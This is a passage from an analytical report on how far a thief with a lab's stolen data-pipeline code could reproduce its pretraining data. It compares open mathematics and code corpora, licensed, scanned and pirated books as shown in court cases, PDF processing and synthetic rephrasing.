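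### The size of the private remainder

There is a fair case that open recipes have nearly closed the gap. Reflection AI itself relies on many public ideas, including Ai2's repeat rates, MinHash and the basic method behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Its tests also suggest that general web text no longer separates the leading models much. The company compared Beam's base model, after midtraining, with base models from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi. On HellaSwag, all four scored between 89.8% and 90.5%. The differences were much larger in mathematics and programming:

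| Test | Beam | The three others |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 90.3% | 89.8–90.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 86.6% | 81.3–88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 72.6% | 68.5–79.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 38.3–39.6% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 63.7% | 1.9–11.5% |

None of the four is fully open, so the table can't show directly where a model like K2-V2 would stand. Reflection AI also ran many of the tests itself, and the number of worked examples in the prompt varied between models, but the differences in mathematics and programming are too large to come only from the test set-up. The company attributes them to its emphasis on these subjects. Midtraining added about 950 billion tokens, much of it text that models had written or reworked from research papers, licensed textbooks and code repositories. Neither an open recipe for filtering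 web pages nor a lab's own web filters would supply that material.

The best evidence that private web pipelines are still ahead is the 35% gain in compute efficiency that Reflection AI measured for its unpublished classifier over DataComp-LM's. The leading labs may well have better classifiers, since Reflection's model, Beam, trails other open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* reports that Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.6. Those scores are a poor guide to data quality, however, because they depend heavily on the training that follows pretraining. Published evidence probably understates the leading labs' advantage, because a lab gains least from publishing the methods that put it furthest ahead.

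However, the 35% is measured against a classifier from 2024, and public methods have improved since then. BERT did better than fastText in Marin's tests, Meituan has described how to keep more technical pages, and ReScraper is free to download. Nobody has published a comparison of Reflection AI's classifier with these newer methods, but its advantage over the best of them is probably smaller than 35%. The gap between private and public methods for general English text is therefore probably modest and shrinking. The gap is harder to judge for code, scanned documents and technical pages, where companies publish fewer measurements and public collections are smaller. A thief would be more likely to find something new in a lab's parser, its filters for technical text and its PDF processing than in its rules for ordinary web pages.

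## Can a published recipe be rerun on public crawls with the same result?

Several developers have published a data recipe but kept the data it produced. Anyone who tried to repeat the work had the recipe and Common Crawl but not the corpus, much like a thief with stolen pipeline code. The thief would be somewhat better off, because code contains the exact thresholds and trained classifiers that a written description often omits. The best-documented cases are mathematical web pages and RefinedWeb, a general web corpus. Source-code datasets offer a looser comparison.

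### DeepSeek's search for mathematical pages

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a mathematics model on 120 billion tokens selected from Common Crawl. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the selection process step by step, but the company did not release the selected text.

The seed corpus for the search was *OpenWebMath* (2023), an open collection of 6.3 million mathematical web pages. DeepSeek trained a fastText classifier on 500,000 of these pages as good examples and 500,000 random Common Crawl pages as bad ones. It removed duplicate URLs and near-duplicate pages from Common Crawl, then scored the remaining 40 billion pages with the classifier. To decide how many of the top pages to keep, it trained models on the highest-scoring 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens. It kept the top 40 billion tokens in the first round.

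OpenWebMath's pages were not varied enough, so the classifier missed many mathematical pages. DeepSeek therefore looked at whole websites and treated a site as mathematical if the first round had collected more than 10% of its pages. Staff then marked by hand the addresses on these sites that lead to mathematical content, such as the questions section of MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians. DeepSeek added the uncollected pages under these addresses to the seed corpus and used it to train a better classifier. This probably worked because fastText scores a page only by its vocabulary. It may give a low score to a page on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but the rest of the site is strong evidence of the page's subject.

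DeepSeek ran this cycle four times. Nearly 98% of the text found in the fourth round had already turned up in the third, so it stopped with 35.5 million pages. The paper gives the classifier's settings down to the number of training passes (three), but it doesn't include the hand-labeled web addresses.

### Four open corpora with revised methods

Models trained on OpenWebMath, a small specialised corpus, had already done better at mathematics than models trained on 20 times as many tokens of general text. After DeepSeek's paper, four teams built larger open corpora, each revising the method in its own way.

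*InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (Han, Jian and colleagues, 2024) stayed closest to DeepSeek's procedure. The team took 122 billion pages from 44 snapshots and kept the 57.2 billion in Chinese or English. A fastText classifier trained on OpenWebMath, with its threshold set low so that few good pages would be lost, cut these to 9.5 billion, and removing duplicates left 3.9 billion. Instead of marking websites by hand, the team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade about a million pages and trained a stricter classifier on the better ones. The final corpus had 24 million pages and 40 billion tokens, a third the size of DeepSeek's.

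Han's team reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this text scored 26.1% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, compared with 23.8% for a model trained on DeepSeek's corpus. But the 23.8% is DeepSeek's own published figure, and DeepSeek started from a general model, whereas Han's team started from one trained on code. According to Shao and colleagues, training on code first makes a model better at mathematics.

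A matched test by Hugging Face gave a less favorable result. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) continued training the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on each open corpus. The model scored 14% on GSM8K with InfiMM-WebMath and 10% with OpenWebMath, but it did slightly better with OpenWebMath on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek's corpus had beaten OpenWebMath by 12 points on GSM8K and nearly 5 on MATH, so InfiMM-WebMath was probably not as good as DeepSeek's corpus.

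Ben Allal's team blamed the weak results on too little text, too few step-by-step solutions and too many academic papers, and built FineMath to correct this. The team had a judge model grade pages, trained a classifier on the grades, and listed every site with at least ten good pages, adding sites from the two older corpora. It then took in whole sites, much as DeepSeek had done, which gave 7.1 billion pages. A second classifier, for reasoning at middle and high school level, kept 34 billion tokens, about 10 billion of which got the top marks. In the same matched test, training on the top-marked text gave scores about twice as high on GSM8K and six times as high on MATH as training on InfiMM-WebMath.

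That would put FineMath's best text at nearly three times OpenWebMath's GSM8K score, compared with about twice for DeepSeek's corpus. The comparison is rough because the models differed and because a filter for school-level reasoning is bound to help on a test of school word problems. Still, it suggests that a public team had caught up with DeepSeek on this kind of mathematics within about a year, after two earlier corpora had shown what was missing.

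In *MegaMath*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a fastText classifier on OpenWebMath, as DeepSeek had. It worked well on the single Common Crawl snapshot they used to develop it but became less accurate when run on all 99, probably because the mix of pages differs between years. A thief would face the same problem. The usual check had not revealed it, because the classifier's F1 score was over 90% on pages similar to its training examples. On papers, textbooks, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites, the score averaged 81.8%. Cleaning up the text before scoring and changing the training examples raised that to 98.8%. For the final filter, the team retrained the classifier on pages that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had labelled as mathematical, drawn from every snapshot. MegaMath's web portion came to 264 billion tokens, more than twice the size of DeepSeek's corpus.

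NVIDIA found its mathematics pages by pooling the web addresses in OpenWebMath, InfiMM-WebMath, FineMath and MegaMath instead of building a new page finder. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl and that only very simple classifiers are fast enough to scan all of it. When the team tried to make such a classifier catch more technical pages, it let in far more irrelevant ones. Fetching the original HTML for the pooled addresses from Common Crawl gave 229.5 million pages. These free lists served the same purpose as DeepSeek's hand-marked addresses.

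### Why formulas go missing

NVIDIA already had the text of these pages in the four older corpora, but it went back to the HTML because the older extraction had often damaged the formulas. Web pages store formulas in many ways, including LaTeX (the standard typesetting notation for mathematics), MathML (a markup language for equations) and images. Common Crawl often lacks the scripts and style sheets that a browser needs to display the formulas. Ordinary parsers are designed to extract running prose, so they may drop a formula or reduce it to loose symbols.

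Han and colleagues show the effect on a Wikipedia page about Gauss's law. Trafilatura's version introduces the law, omits the equation, and then defines the equation's symbols. A model trained on that text would learn the words around the equation but not the equation.

The teams handled formulas differently. Token counts are in billions and depend slightly on the tokenizer (published counts for OpenWebMath range from 12 to 14.7).

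| Corpus | Tokens | Public? | Treatment of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 | Yes | Special rules for recovering LaTeX |
| DeepSeekMath | 120 | No | Not described |
| InfiMM-WebMath | 40 | Yes | Resiliparse, extended to keep equations and links to images |
| FineMath | 34 (best pages: 9.6) | Yes | OpenWebMath's method |
| MegaMath-Web | 264 (best pages, reworked by a model: 15.1) | Yes | Conversion to LaTeX inside the HTML before the parser runs |
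| Nemotron-CC-Math | 133 (best pages: 52) | Yes | A text browser, then a language model |

NVIDIA's pipeline uses the text browser Lynx, which lays out a page as plain text roughly as a reader would see it. This preserves equations and code indentation, but also menus and headers. Phi-4, an open 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, then removes the menus and headers and rewrites every formula in LaTeX. In a test on 7 million pages, cleanup by Phi-4 led to better mathematics scores than cleanup by three much larger models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. A developer therefore doesn't need a frontier model for this step, though running any model over hundreds of millions of pages takes far more compute than running a parser.

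To measure the effect of extraction separately, Zhou's team took the mathematical pages that its first filter had found in one 2024 snapshot, extracted them in three ways and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of each version. The starting model averaged 11.2 on five mathematics tests. Training on text from plain Trafilatura raised the average to 22.0. Converting the formulas to LaTeX before extraction raised it to 23.8 with Trafilatura and 22.5 with Resiliparse, which left more clutter in the text. With Trafilatura, keeping the formulas increased the gain from training by about a sixth.

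Extraction also changes which pages pass a filter, because the filter scores the parser's output. NVIDIA selected its pages with the same classifier that Hugging Face built for FineMath. After NVIDIA's processing, 45 million pages got top scores, compared with 6.7 million in FineMath, although Hugging Face started with about 30 times as many candidate pages. Some of the difference comes from NVIDIA's longer list of good web addresses, but cleaned-up text probably also scores higher. This fits the earlier point that a stolen classifier may behave differently on another parser's output.

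### Matched tests of the mathematics corpora

Two developers, DeepSeek and NVIDIA, published detailed scores for several corpora, each testing its corpora under identical conditions. DeepSeek trained copies of its 1.3-billion-parameter model for 150 billion tokens on each corpus. NVIDIA started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 9 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 or 300 billion more, 30% of them from the corpus being tested.

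| Test | Mathematics corpus | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 150 billion tokens | None (starting model) | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| | OpenWebMath | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| | DeepSeekMath | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| NVIDIA, 100 billion tokens | OpenWebMath | 71.4% | 29.2% |
| | MegaMath, best pages | 73.5% | 34.0% |
| | FineMath, best pages | 76.0% | 35.8% |
| | Nemotron-CC-Math, best pages | 76.3% | 40.6% |
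| NVIDIA, 300 billion tokens | OpenWebMath | 76.4% | 34.2% |
| | MegaMath-Web | 78.2% | 31.6% |
| | FineMath | 79.5% | 34.6% |
| | Nemotron-CC-Math | 80.1% | 44.2% |

Part of DeepSeek's lead over OpenWebMath came from size. Training on 150 billion tokens meant about 11 passes over OpenWebMath, and the scores of the model trained on it soon levelled off. Size mattered less than quality in NVIDIA's tests, where MegaMath-Web, the largest corpus in the table, did worse on MATH than OpenWebMath, which is about an eighteenth of its size.

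NVIDIA's corpus leads on GSM8K by less than a point, which could be chance, but on MATH it leads the next best corpus by 5 to 10 points. Models trained on it also did better on most coding tests, which NVIDIA attributes to code snippets that older parsers had lost. But each team's corpus tends to do best in that team's own tests. Zhou's team found that MegaMath's best pages beat FineMath's by at least 4%, while FineMath's were ahead on both measures in NVIDIA's test.

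Outsiders can't train on DeepSeek's corpus, so NVIDIA's tests leave it out, and no public matched test can show whether a rebuilt corpus equals the original. Nemotron-CC-Math, which appeared 18 months after DeepSeek's paper, is probably at least as good for English mathematics, since it has about as many tokens and beats OpenWebMath by a wide margin. DeepSeek's corpus also has a lot of Chinese text, which raised its model's score on CMATH, a Chinese test, to 41.5%, against 16.8% for a model trained on OpenWebMath. NVIDIA's tests were all in English. A lab can also catch up without mining the web. In *MIND* (2024), a model trained on dialogues that another model had written from a small seed corpus matched the mathematics scores of a model trained on DeepSeek's 120 billion tokens.

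Developers already use the open corpora at scale. The mathematics portion of *K2-V2*'s training data, about 344 billion tokens, combines MegaMath, InfiMM-WebMath, OpenWebMath and two other public collections. But private collections have grown too. Zhou's team puts the corpus behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models at a trillion tokens.

### Source code

No public team has tried to rebuild a particular private code corpus, so for code we can only compare public collections with what companies report. The Stack v2, a public collection, holds about 32 terabytes of source code from Software Heritage, an archive of public software. Ben Allal and colleagues report that the filtered version, which an open project used to train its StarCoder2 models, has 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages. RefineCode, the filtered corpus of the open code model OpenCoder, supplied most of the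 code in K2-V2's training data.

Beam's 3.65 trillion tokens of unique code include at most 0.46 trillion from web pages about programming, so at least 3.2 trillion come from source files and notebooks. That is about three and a half times as much as in the StarCoder2 set. Public code could still fill a corpus of Beam's size if the filters kept enough of it, because The Stack v2 would hold roughly 8 to 10 trillion tokens before filtering, at 3 to 4 bytes per token.

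The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection AI's filters for code in some detail. Public tools identify each file's programming language and text encoding, and other detectors look for licences, machine-generated code and copies of outside libraries. The company removes very large files and files with restrictive licences. When the same file occurs in several projects, the company keeps the copy from the project with the most stars and forks, which are signs of popularity on code-sharing sites.

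Notebooks, which mix code with notes and results, go through a separate process because programmers often use them for rough work. The software turns each one into a plain script, deletes the results and replaces images with short placeholders. It drops notebooks that are too damaged to repair.

The next filters remove generated code, copied libraries and files that are mostly repetition or raw data, such as tables of numbers and subtitles. The company sets separate limits on file size, line length and the share of letters for each programming language, after checking how these measures are distributed in that language. Finally, it reduces the share of overrepresented languages, configuration files and files that programming tools generate.

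A skilled engineer could write most of these filters from the description. The description omits the limits for each language and the final reductions, and Reflection AI doesn't report how much any step improves the model. A thief would get the numbers but have to test them to learn which matter.

Public tests suggest that filtering code carefully is worth the effort. Ben Allal's team took about 450 billion tokens in the 15 largest languages of the StarCoder2 set, trained a separate quality classifier for each language and kept 125 billion. It then compared continued training on the original code with continued training on the filtered code, using about 14 billion tokens per language. Filtering raised the score on short programming tasks from 20.7 to 25.6 for Python and from 16.7 to 24.8 for C++. Java did better with a looser threshold than the one used for the other languages. The classifiers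 favour well-explained, educational code, which may suit short test problems better than work on large software projects.

### Rebuilding RefinedWeb

RefinedWeb was the web corpus behind the Falcon models in 2023. Its developers described the method but released only part of the text. Hugging Face originally meant FineWeb to be an open reconstruction of RefinedWeb. The team used the same parser, Trafilatura, and similar basic heuristic rules, but models trained on its data matched those trained on RefinedWeb only after the team switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately, as described earlier.

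Guilherme Penedo was the first author of both the RefinedWeb and FineWeb papers, so FineWeb didn't test whether outsiders could follow the RefinedWeb recipe. Even with his inside knowledge of the original work, he still needed ablations to match it on a larger set of crawls, which is evidence that settings transfer poorly from one pool of text to another.

DataComp-LM also started from RefinedWeb's heuristic rules, but it changed the parser and the deduplication method and added a fastText classifier, so its scores don't show how closely the rules alone would reproduce RefinedWeb's result. In the comparison of classifiers described earlier, the rebuilt corpus beat RefinedWeb or fell short of it depending on which examples of good text the classifier was trained on. RefinedWeb's recipe didn't cover that choice, which only training runs could settle.

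### What the code would have saved

Most of the rebuilders' experiments were small. By the same rough estimate used earlier, each of NVIDIA's 300-billion-token runs took about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than half a percent of Beam's pretraining. The slow part was working out what to test. Hugging Face had to notice that the older mathematics corpora lacked worked solutions, and NVIDIA had to decide that the text itself needed to be extracted again.

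A thief with DeepSeek's files would have had its final classifier and marked addresses, and could have skipped the four rounds of searching. But Zhou's team and Hugging Face ran into problems when they applied a working method to more snapshots, and the same could happen to a thief who runs a lab's code on different crawls. The code would run without errors, so the thief would have to train models on the output to learn that a classifier had drifted or that deduplication had removed the wrong pages.

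## Which training data does the pipeline code not bring with it?

Frontier labs also train on text that public crawls don't contain, and copying the pipeline code would not give a thief that text. The main kinds are licensed archives of news, forum posts and reference works; books a lab has bought and scanned; posts by a platform's own users; commercial crawls; large collections of PDFs; and private code.

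Labs once trained models mostly on data that anyone could download. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took about two-thirds of the training data for its first two Llama models, released in 2023, from Common Crawl. The rest came from freely downloadable sources such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and Books3, a collection of pirated books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives this account in Kadrey v. Meta, a lawsuit by thirteen authors. In April 2025, Meta described Llama 4's training data only as a mix of "publicly available, licensed data and information from Meta's products and services", according to Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025).

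A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of public generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, its volume and the dates of collection. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing partly that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets. A federal court declined to suspend the law, and xAI's appeal was pending in mid-2026, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law. If xAI is right, even a list of sources has commercial value, though a thief who had the list would still have to get the text.

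### Licensed archives, users' posts and private code

News publishers and forums sell access to their archives. OpenAI, for example, has an agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, and Reddit sells access to its users' posts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions licensed advanced textbooks, which Reflection AI used along with academic papers as raw material for midtraining. Other models turned derivations from these texts into exercises and rewrote dense passages as tutorials. A thief with the code would still need the textbooks to repeat the rewriting. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, Beam was also pretrained on licensed private datasets, though Reflection AI doesn't list them separately in its published mixture.

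A social media platform's user posts are the hardest source to replace because only the platform holds all of them, but their value for pretraining is unclear. A Meta witness in the Kadrey case said that a model trained only on social media posts would be poor at writing code. Such posts probably help more with informal language and recent events than with technical skills.

Private code is the least documented kind. A large software company could train on internal repositories that no crawler reaches. Reflection AI, which built Beam mainly for programming, instead describes midtraining on repositories from the code-sharing site GitHub, along with their issues, proposed changes and edit histories. It left out repositories with few stars, no recent activity or restrictive licences. Edit histories probably add information that the files alone lack, since they show how programmers found and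 fixed faults. A thief with the lab's filters could collect similar material.

### Books that labs bought, scanned or pirated

The most detailed public account of how a lab gathers books comes from Bartz v. Anthropic, a 2024 lawsuit by three authors in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) sets out the facts. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from three online collections. In early 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences, let the talks lapse, and bought print copies in bulk instead.

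Anthropic spent many millions of dollars buying millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text.

Anthropic's engineers then picked subsets of this library for different models and tested the effect of training on more, fewer or different books. The company also had a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixes, which it gave to the plaintiffs and took back in April 2025. Such a file would be useful to a thief who had the pipeline code, because it would show how much weight the lab gave to books it had tested, and it would be a tiny fraction of the library's size.

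The library is large, but small beside a web corpus. At 100,000 words per book, seven million copies would come to about 0.9 trillion tokens, or some 4 terabytes of plain text, while Beam's mixture has 13.7 trillion unique tokens. The library's unique text is smaller still because many of the copies were duplicates, with Anthropic holding up to five copies of some of the plaintiffs' books.

Alsup wrote that Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective route to a world-class model. Customers wanted Claude to write accurately and compellingly, so the company came to value well-edited writing most. But he also wrote that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples, and on energy for extra training. This is a judge's reading of the evidence in a pretrial ruling, in which he held gaps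 in the record against Anthropic and cited no benchmark scores. Still, it suggests that a lab can at least partly replace books with money and compute.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic only replaced its paper copies with digital ones, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026, as reported in The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately.

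Anthropic's copyright settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Scripps News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over books used to train*. That figure reflects the legal risk of piracy, so it is a poor measure of how much a book improves a model. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files that the settlement covers, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). A thief who broke in afterwards would find the scanned books but not those files.

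### Meta's measurements

Meta first tried to license books for AI training, but authors rather than publishers usually hold those rights, and only one publisher named a price. An article in *The Atlantic*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes Meta's internal messages. In one, a senior manager on the Llama team wrote that "books are actually more important than web data". In another, a director of engineering warned that licensing a single book would weaken the company's fair-use defence. In spring 2023, after staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from LibGen, a pirate library that held more than 7.5 million of them by the time of the article.

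The court filings include an internal Meta document with the company's own results from book ablations, which labs rarely reveal. According to *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models*, which drew on the filings, Meta replaced part of its training data with LibGen books and retrained Llama. Adding science, technology and fiction books raised performance by 4.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, while adding only fiction raised it by 6%. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, the gains reached 5.5%.

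Business Insider equates a 5% gain on BoolQ with almost 800 more correct answers out of 15,942. That holds only if the gain is in percentage points of accuracy, which the article doesn't make clear. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, cited a test question to Business Insider about whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*, and argued that a model needs the books to be sure of the answer. However, BoolQ normally supplies a short passage that contains the answer, so Meta's gain more likely came from better reading of prose than from facts in the books.

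Another odd result is that fiction alone helped more than fiction with science and technology. Random variation between runs could explain this, or stories may suit these two tests better than textbooks do. Meta's expert witness stressed in court that books are "long but consistent", which helps a model learn to use a lot of text at once. Neither BoolQ nor SIQA tests this benefit because both use short texts, so the published figures may miss much of what books contribute.

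Outside researchers have tried to measure how books affect finished models. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, asked models from four companies to fill in missing words from books that were in Books3 and books that were not. The legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, accepts that Books3 measurably affected what the models remember, but objects that recalling words from particular books is weak evidence of how well a model summarises, reasons or follows instructions. His objection applies here too, because a thief who wanted the lab's data quality would care about general ability, not recall of particular books.

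The Kadrey order favoured Meta, but the judge limited it to the thirteen plaintiffs, who he said had made the wrong arguments. He expected that in many circumstances companies would need to pay for the works they train on. Claims that Meta also uploaded pirated books while downloading them are still open, and AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* puts the next ruling on them in early 2027. Such rulings constrain companies that authors can sue. Someone who had already stolen a lab's code would probably also use a pirated library, where he could find many of the lab's books despite the legal restrictions on them.

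### Commercial crawls

Reflection AI hasn't published how many of Beam's 245 billion raw pages came from third-party providers and how many from Common Crawl. It also hasn't published an ablation that compares the two sources. A commercial crawler might reach sites that block Common Crawl, visit more pages on each site, or save pages as a browser displays them, with their formulas intact.

Extra pages also let a lab be more selective. Beam's general English text came to 14.9 trillion tokens after heuristic filtering, and Reflection AI kept the best 45%. If half of that text came from commercial providers, a thief with only the public half could apply the same quality standard, but a run as long as Beam's would go through each page three times on average instead of 1.5 times. He could avoid the extra repetition by keeping twice as large a share of his pages, but he would have to accept worse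 ones. Returns fall quickly only after a handful of passes, so the loss on English web text might be modest. It would be larger if the providers' pages were also better than Common Crawl's.

### Reading PDFs by machine

Many textbooks, reports and scientific papers exist mainly as PDFs, a format that records where each character sits on a page but often not the reading order. Older documents may be only photographs of pages. This is why Reflection AI has a model transcribe page images instead of extracting the text directly.

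The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the process in some detail:

1. The software rejects corrupt and encrypted files, along with PDFs of many thousands of pages, which are usually of very low quality.
2. Ordinary processors draw each page as an image while graphics chips transcribe the pages already drawn. Transcription takes twice as long as drawing, so the graphics chips set the pace.
3. The transcription model writes HTML that preserves tables and equations.
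4. The software retries a page that fails. After three failed retries it gives up on the page, and it drops any document with more than two such pages.
5. Filters remove pages that are blank, repetitive or uninformative.
6. The software converts the rest to Markdown, a simple text format, strips headers and footers, and joins the pages in order. It then drops documents with too little text.

The filters show how much know-how this stage takes. A transcription model sometimes invents text for an empty page, so the software detects blank pages from the image rather than the transcript, by measuring contrast and searching for shapes that resemble printed characters. This catches 96.5% of blank pages and wrongly removes 0.06% of clean ones.

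Repetition is harder to judge, because a table can legitimately contain many similar rows. The detector combines signals such as how well the text compresses and how often lines recur, and weights them according to the kind of page region. For uninformative pages, such as indexes and bare reference lists, the company trained a fastText classifier on examples labelled by a judge model. The classifier also uses whether a page comes from the start, middle or end of the document.

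Reflection AI doesn't give the size of its PDF collection, but its mixture allows a rough estimate. The STEM category holds 2.69 trillion unique tokens. The test of standard filters described earlier implies that the mixture contains 2.0 to 2.3 trillion tokens of technical web text, of which at most 0.46 trillion are about code. That leaves 0.4 to 1.1 trillion STEM tokens that did not come from web pages, presumably mostly from PDFs. The PDF total would be higher if the company put some PDFs in other categories.

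Reflection AI found that better processing of documents helped about as much as adding more of them. A thief who stole the pipeline code would get the better processing. But Reflection AI also saw no clear drop in the benefit of adding good documents, within the range it tested, so the thief would keep losing quality for every good document he lacked.

Someone with only the pipeline code could find many PDFs in public. Hugging Face's FinePDFs, a corpus released in 2025, contains about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs in many languages. Common Crawl's own copies are less useful because it cuts off long files. A PDF keeps its index at the end, so software often can't open a shortened copy. Reflection AI doesn't name the source of its PDFs, so it is unknown whether they are better than the public ones.

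### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Some developers have chosen not to use private or unlicensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books and educational material. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one for 1 trillion tokens and one for 2 trillion. They performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were trained on unlicensed text for a similar number of tokens.

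This shows that a developer can build a useful model without licensing deals, scanned books or most of the web, though the result is modest by current standards. The second Llama model scored about 45% on MMLU, while DataComp-LM's model of the same size, trained mostly on filtered Common Crawl pages, scored 63.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from better filters and a different training set-up, so it doesn't show how much unlicensed web text helps.

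The comparison also overstates a thief's disadvantage. Kandpal's team excluded most ordinary web pages because their owners had not granted an open licence, and a thief would have no reason to do the same. DataComp-LM is closer to a thief's position, since it used public crawls and no private archives. But it didn't include a matching model trained with private sources added, so its score can't show how much those sources would contribute. MMLU would also be a poor measure of their value, because it mostly tests textbook knowledge, which the public web covers well. It wouldn't show whether private sources make a model better at writing, long documents or recent events.

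### How much quality the private share supplies

For most private sources a thief could find a partial substitute:

| Private source | Nearest free substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed news and forum posts | Copies in public crawls | Paywalled articles and many recent posts |
| Bought and scanned books | Pirated libraries | Titles that nobody else has digitised |
| A platform's user data | Little | Nearly everything that sits behind a login |
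| Commercial crawls | Common Crawl | Sites that it can't or doesn't visit |
| PDF collections | FinePDFs | Documents that are not on the open web |
| Private code | The Stack v2 | Companies' unpublished software |

The published measurements aren't enough to estimate how much extra compute would make up for these gaps. Meta gives figures for two tests, and Reflection AI says only that good documents kept helping, without giving numbers. Reflection AI gives a compute efficiency for its web classifier, but neither company gives one for a private source.

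Most other evidence comes from prices. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Jia and Nagaraj mention a reported $60 million a year for Reddit's data. The court's order in the Kadrey case records that Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. These sums show that labs expect the material to be useful, but they cover more than training text. OpenAI's deal also lets it display News Corp's articles in its answers, and any licence protects the buyer from lawsuits. A thief would get neither benefit from the text alone, so the prices overstate what he would lose without it.

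Prices can also understate the value of a source. Meta gave up on licences once it found that LibGen already held most of the books certain publishers were offering. A pirated copy costs little, however much the book improves a model.

Labs almost certainly have better numbers on how much each data source improves a model. One Meta engineer mentions running more than 100 ablations for Llama 4 and earlier models. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* quotes Vincent as saying that labs keep such results secret because publishing them would help copyright owners work out how much the labs owe them. A thief who took the ablation records along with the code would learn which of the missing sources to replace first.

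## Could a thief regenerate a lab's synthetic pretraining data?

Labs also train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models, called teachers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, lists AI-generated text among the training data of frontier models. A stolen pipeline would probably include the prompts the lab gave its teacher, but the teacher may be a model the lab has never released.

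### Rephrasing and generation

How much a thief could regenerate depends on how the lab made the text. In rephrasing, a teacher model rewrites a real page in another form, such as a textbook passage or a list of questions and answers, so most of the facts come from the page. In generation, the teacher writes new text from a topic or a short seed, and the facts come from its own training.

In 2023, Tiny Stories showed that very small models could be trained on simple stories written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft trained its Phi models on a mix of generated text and web pages. Cosmopedia, an open dataset from 2024, holds over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model.

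Rephrasing became popular with WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), which Maini and colleagues published in 2024. They had a fairly small model rewrite web pages in several styles, which sped up pretraining more than threefold in tests with models of about 1.3 billion parameters. NVIDIA then applied the idea to a whole web corpus to make Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, about 2 trillion of them rephrased.

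Many large models now train on synthetic text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) lists Microsoft's Phi-4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Arcee's Trinity Large among models pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. JD.com raised the synthetic share of its training data above 60% during midtraining, according to *JoyAI-LLM Flash*.

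### One page, four rewrites

Niklaus's team, mostly from Hugging Face, has published its prompts and four rewrites of the same page. The page comes from a 2013 Common Crawl snapshot and is about the architect Paul Revere Williams. To produce each rewrite, the software sent SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, a short set of instructions followed by the page's text.

The tutorial instructions, about 40 words long, call for a step-by-step guide that keeps all essential information, but SmolLM2 returned a title and an abstract of Williams's career. The second prompt calls for a table of the main facts, followed by one question that the table answers. SmolLM2's table listed seven celebrity clients, and its question was who had used Williams's designs, but its answer included an eighth client missing from the table. The third prompt calls for a list of frequently asked questions.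 SmolLM2 wrote paragraphs with headings on Williams's early years, clients and staircases, without any questions.

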